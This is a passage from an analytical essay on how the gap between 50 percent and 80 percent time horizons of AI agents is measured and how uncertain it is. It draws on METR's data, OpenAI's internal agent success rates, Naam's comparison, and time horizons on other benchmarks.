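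ErnestScribbler doesn't mention the 80 percent horizon in summarizing these results. The adjustment for failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, could also change the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. If it raised an agent's 80 percent horizon by 28 percent and its 50 percent horizon by 47 percent, that ratio would grow by 15 percent.

### An interval for the ratio

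Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so their errors are related. The published intervals for the two horizons are therefore not enough to estimate the uncertainty of their ratio.

Suppose one resample contains harder tasks and gives an agent a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 24 minutes. Another contains easier tasks and gives the same agent a 50 percent horizon of 6 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 72 minutes. Both horizons are three times as long in the second resample, but the ratio between them is still 5. If most of the uncertainty came from differences in task difficulty like this, the ratio would be much more certain than either horizon.

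Other resamples move the horizons in opposite directions. If one includes several short tasks that a strong agent failed, the agent's curve becomes flatter, and the ratio changes more than either horizon does.

The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a ratio of 5, if each horizon has a 95 percent interval of a factor of two either way:

| Correlation between errors in the two horizons (logarithms) | 95 percent interval for the ratio |
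| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 0 | 1.9 to 13 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 to 17 |

The published intervals for the horizons are the same in all four rows, so they can't tell us which row is right.

The solution is to calculate the ratio in each resample and take the middle 95 percent of those ratios. This would take almost no extra work. According to Kwa, reproducing METR's analysis already involves roughly 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap, and the slope of each fit gives the ratio directly.

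METR's TH1.1 release gives intervals for 50 percent horizons and doubling times, but neither it nor Barry's note gives one for the ratio. METR has published its data and code, so outsiders could calculate that interval.

Comparing two models' ratios also requires each resample to contain the same tasks for both models, so that the errors they share can cancel. According to Barry, METR's bootstrap for individual horizons runs separately for each model, so its intervals can't simply be combined into an interval for the difference between two models.

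The same reasoning applies to doubling times. The three-day difference between the 80 percent and 50 percent figures can be disregarded because it implies a change in the ratio far smaller than so few models could reveal. The 80 percent figure of 204 days also lies well inside the interval of 166 to 240 days for the 50 percent figure, but that alone doesn't show that the two horizons grew equally fast. The two trends share many of their errors, so the data could in principle measure the difference between them more precisely than either doubling time.

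### How large a change would stand out?

A simple calculation gives a sense of what 12 models can show. Suppose METR tests one new model every two months for two years, and their ratios scatter around the trend by half a doubling, so that a typical ratio is about 1.4 times too high or too low. For a straight line fitted to the base-2 logarithms of the ratios,

standard error of the slope = s / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

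where:

- s is the scatter, here 0.5 doublings.
- xᵢ is each model's release date in years.
- x̄ is the average release date.

For 12 dates two months apart, the square root is about 2.0, so the standard error is 0.25 doublings a year. A trend usually has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from noise, which here is half a doubling a year, or a factor of 1.4. A ratio of 5 would therefore have to rise to about 7 or fall to about 3.5 within a year for the trend to be detectable.

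Even then, researchers would find the trend only about half the time, because random variation would make it look weaker the other half. For them to have an 80 percent chance of finding it, the ratio would have to change by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

Doubling times of 207 days for the 50 percent horizon and 204 days for the 80 percent horizon imply that the ratio between them narrows by 1.8 percent a year, or 0.026 doublings, which is about a tenth of the standard error. METR would need more than 4,000 models to detect so small a change in two years.

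Covering a longer period reduces the standard error. With 12 models spread evenly over six years, it falls to about 0.08 doublings a year, but this still adds up to half a doubling over the whole period, so only a total change of about a factor of two would be clearly detectable. The real data are less favorable, because few of the models are from the early years and GPT-2's ratio is almost unknown.

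The published TH1.1 figures allow a rough version of the test. They include both horizons, as calculated before METR's correction, for twenty models from March 2023 to February 2026. I divided each model's 50 percent horizon by its 80 percent horizon and fitted a line to the logarithms of these ratios. The gap widens by about 5 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from a narrowing of 10 percent a year to a widening of 24 percent. Without Claude Opus 4.6, the line is flat.

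The scatter around this line is about 0.4 doublings, so the half doubling assumed above was reasonable. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and ignores rounding and errors in the curve fit. Still, the figures do not fit a ratio that steadily grew or shrank by a factor of 1.4 a year, which would have multiplied or divided it by almost three over those three years.

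Testing over a longer period would help most. If METR kept testing one model every two months for four years instead of two, the standard error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.09 doublings a year. But all the models would have to attempt the same tasks, and METR has introduced a new suite about every ten months. Each change restarts the series unless METR also runs the older models on the new tasks, and some of those models are no longer available.

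## Does the gap look the same outside METR's tasks?

On other kinds of work, the gap between the two horizons can be much narrower or much wider than on METR's tasks, depending on how well the time humans take predicts which tasks are hard for AI. The gap is narrower on competitive programming problems, and so wide on questions about videos that a time horizon means little. The most useful recent data, from OpenAI's research staff, fit a steady ratio of about 5 between the two horizons almost as well as a ratio that doubled during 2026.

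### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often the company's coding agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. An AI agent judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

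OpenAI followed this up in November with estimates of success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them for two bands of task length. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how much the odds of success grew:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
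| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9× |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6× |

Both bands gained a little over 20 percentage points, but the longer tasks improved more in odds, the measure a logistic curve uses. That makes the curve flatter and the horizon ratio larger.

Two points are enough to draw a logistic curve. Placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a slope of 0.69 per doubling of task length in March and 0.46 in October. The first row of the next table shows the resulting horizons. The second row uses one slope for both months, like the shared slope that predicted METR's data best:

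| Curve | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Ratio, March to October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate slopes | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 13 min to 16 min | 4 to 8 |
| Shared slope | 37 min to 2 h 30 min | 7 min to 28 min | 5.3 to 5.3 |

With separate slopes, the 80 percent horizon hardly grew and the gap doubled, but with a shared slope, both horizons quadrupled and the gap didn't change. The shared slope still reproduces all four success rates to within 1.5 percentage points, which is probably less than the error in the rates themselves.

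The two rows give fairly similar 50 percent horizons for October because that horizon lies inside the shorter band. The 80 percent horizons are two to four doublings below the shortest tasks in either band, so they depend almost entirely on the slope. The October ratio would be 5 if October's success rate for the longer band had been 32 percent instead of 35, and 18 if it had been 38 percent.

### Missing outcomes, human help and a changing workload

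OpenAI's September analysis included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Leaving out the rest can change the success rate substantially. Suppose that, out of 100 short tasks, 60 succeed, 15 fail and 25 have an uncertain outcome. The reported rate is 60 out of 75, or 80 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 85 percent. If uncertain outcomes are more common on longer tasks, excluding them also changes the slope.

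Human help matters even more for long tasks. According to OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. The November figures count only successes without such help, which makes them more like METR's, because none of METR's tasks involve a multi-turn exchange between an agent and a person.

If half of all successes in October needed help, counting those assisted successes would raise the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks from 35 to 70 percent and push the 50 percent horizon past eight hours. The low unassisted rates can therefore be compatible with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher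 a few days.

Counting only unassisted success may also be too harsh. A researcher who has a new idea or changes plans might interrupt an agent that would have finished the original task, which never happens in METR's tests.

The work also changed over the year. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change outside the company, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

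Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could bias the success rates in either direction. As researchers trust their agents more, they may hand over harder tasks, which lowers the rates and hides some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks suit an agent, which raises the rates even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

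Success rates vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If all the tasks in one month were serving code, and monitoring replaced 39 percent of them in a later month, the overall success rate would rise from 25 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase since March. Monitoring did become a noticeably larger part of what agents do at OpenAI between January and August.

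Selective delegation could also flatten the curve. Trying an agent on a ten-minute task takes little effort, so researchers might delegate almost any short task and be choosier about ones that take a day. The long tasks in the data would then be unusually suitable for agents, and success would fall less with length than it does on a fixed set of tasks. If researchers became better at choosing long tasks during 2026, the ratio would appear to grow for that reason alone.

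Even without selection, this mixture of work should produce a fairly wide gap. The odds of success on monitoring are 11 times those on serving code. With a slope of 0.6, making a task 16 times longer would lower the odds by the same factor. If the two types of task take people about equally long, much of what makes OpenAI's work hard for agents is something other than how long it takes people.

### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

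Naam used the same OpenAI data, along with data from Google, to argue that METR's horizons are weak evidence about real work. Naam compared the horizons in each company's data with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. At 80 percent success, the predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with horizons 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

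Naam got the larger multiples, 133 and 177, by comparing the companies' figures with the predicted horizon of the best model available on September 1, which was 26.7 hours. This implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. If the comparison of the same models also uses these internal figures, their predicted METR horizons are a little over six hours. About a factor of four in the larger multiples therefore comes from using a stronger model.

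Twelve minutes is below both October estimates in the table above, 16 and 28 minutes. If the 50 percent horizon were about two and a quarter hours, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon would be about 11. That would be larger than almost all of METR's published ratios, but the 12 minutes may come from a different month or a different set of task lengths.

For Google, Naam used the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. A 9-minute horizon at 80 percent doesn't show how wide the gap is without a 50 percent horizon for comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does fit Naam's general picture. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concluded that some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

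Naam blames the discrepancy partly on how researchers build benchmarks. A program must be able to mark each result as a success or a failure, which favors clear-cut tasks over the messier ones that people do at work. In support of this, METR found in follow-up research that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring considers their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Another likely reason is that OpenAI's time estimates may describe researchers who already know the company's code, whereas METR times newcomers. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. A 12-minute task at OpenAI could then take an outsider between one hour and three and a half, which would reduce the discrepancy from a factor of 33 to a factor of between 2 and 7. This adjustment would lengthen both of OpenAI's horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between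 them would not change.

Testing Naam's claim that dependable performance lags especially far behind requires comparing horizons on METR's tasks and OpenAI's work at both thresholds. If GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is about 40 hours, as press coverage suggests, and OpenAI's researchers mostly used this model in October, the horizons differ by a factor of about 18 at 50 percent. At 80 percent, they differ by a factor of 33. So most of the difference is already there at 50 percent, and moving to 80 percent increases it by less than a factor of two.

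Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The curves with separate slopes also show slow growth, with the 80 percent horizon rising by only about 30 percent in seven months. With a shared slope, the horizon instead doubles every three and a half months, about as fast as in METR's latest trend.

### Three objections

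Naam's post ends by discussing three objections: that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for predicting METR horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some tasks at the two companies may be impossible.

The index is a weak part of the comparison, because METR did not measure the horizons that Naam uses. But Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, from April 2026, is still more than 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although that model is older and from another company. An error in the index could therefore halve the discrepancy but would not remove it.

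It is harder to judge whether Anthropic is far ahead, because its figures do not measure time horizons. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate does not include success rates by task length, so neither the 50 percent nor the 80 percent horizon can be calculated from it.

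The objection about impossible tasks matters most for the gap. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, for example because the request is ambiguous, the data don't exist, or the idea doesn't work. If a share m of tasks of every length is impossible, the success curve becomes

chance of success = (1 − m) × σ(β(log h − log t))

and can never rise above 1 − m. Take an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 on the tasks that can be done:

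| Share of impossible tasks | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 h | 48 min | 5 |
| 5% | 3 h 32 min | 35 min | 6 |
| 10% | 3 h 5 min | 22 min | 9 |
| 15% | 2 h 39 min | 10 min | 16 |
| 20% | 2 h 13 min | none | – |

If one task in ten is impossible, the 80 percent horizon falls by more than half and the 50 percent horizon by less than a quarter. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80 percent horizon. METR has the same problem at 99 percent because some of its tasks are broken. Badly specified requests are common in real work, so the problem could arise there at 80 percent.

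In this example, making 19 percent of the tasks impossible would shorten the 80 percent horizon 33-fold, so impossible tasks could in principle explain Naam's whole discrepancy at that threshold. They are a much weaker explanation at 50 percent. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 should pass about 91 percent of feasible two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents passed 46 percent of the tasks in that range, so about half of those tasks would have to be impossible to explain the result.

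Some evidence suggests that fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks are impossible. Agents completed 79 percent of monitoring tasks, so at most 21 percent of those were impossible. Excluding uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, probably also removes some impossible requests. If half of two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, a success rate of 46 percent would already be close to the maximum, so the rate should soon stop rising. Data from the next few months could test this.

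Impossible tasks could also make the gap seem to grow as agents improve, because a standard logistic curve flattens to account for them, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks. Under the formula, a fixed share of impossible tasks widens the ratio but doesn't change it over time, since both horizons grow in proportion to h. Suppose 15 percent of tasks are impossible and the slope on the others stays at 0.6. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's two bands would then give a ratio of 5 for an agent with a one-hour horizon on feasible tasks, 6 for a four-hour horizon and 11 for a 16-hour one. This could explain part of the apparent doubling at OpenAI.

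Impossible tasks could put a ceiling on success, but so could agents misreading a fixed share of requests or producing a fixed share of work that is too untidy to use. In the second case, the failures would be the agents' own, and a low 80 percent horizon would be a fair warning to users. Giving the failed tasks to people would help distinguish the two cases, since people should complete most of them if the agents were at fault.

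### Benchmarks in other domains

METR's July 2025 study compared time horizons across nine existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions, programming and computer use. It extends the growth trend well beyond METR's own tasks but provides less evidence about the ratio between 80 percent and 50 percent horizons.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. The ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is therefore about 5 for every model on such a benchmark, by assumption. This applies to OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, where horizons were far shorter than in programming. The published scores there would look the same whether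 the 80 percent horizon was a fifth of the 50 percent horizon or a fiftieth.

The assumption introduces little error into 50 percent horizons. When METR applied the shortcut to its own tasks, the results were usually within 25 percent of those from the full method.

METR could fit a slope for some benchmarks because they publish results for individual questions or for easy, medium and hard groups. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, METR found a slope much steeper than 0.6. A slope of 1.2, for instance, would make the 50 percent horizon only 2.2 times the 80 percent horizon. METR suspected that the hard problems on LiveCodeBench are harder for reasons besides length. If so, the narrow gap reflects how difficulty rises with length on this benchmark, and is little evidence of how dependable the models are.

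METR also checked whether the slope changed as models improved, which is the closest its study comes to testing for a trend in the ratio. The slope was consistent across weaker and stronger models on LiveCodeBench, on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest and on METR's own suite. It was flatter for stronger models on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on Video-MME, a test of video understanding.

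Both exceptions have a plausible explanation unrelated to consistency. The slope became flatter as the benchmarks saturated, when the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. The few remaining errors may then come more from flaws in the questions than from their length. METR proposed checking whether wrong answer keys caused the low slope of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond. A wrong key would widen the measured gap in the same way as an impossible task.

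Time horizons aren't meaningful for video questions, because a video's length is a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer. A person can skip through a video to find an answer, and a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR calculated that its success rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Since it reaches 80 percent at around two minutes, its 50 percent horizon would be about 500 times its 80 percent horizon. That ratio doesn't show that the model is a hundred times less dependable at watching videos than at programming.

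For this reason, METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, which corresponds to a ratio of about 47. It also warned against replacing human time with other measures of a task's size. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant correlation with whether o1 could do it. A horizon measured in dollars would therefore have a very large gap between 50 and 80 percent, even though METR's suite tests the same kind of work.
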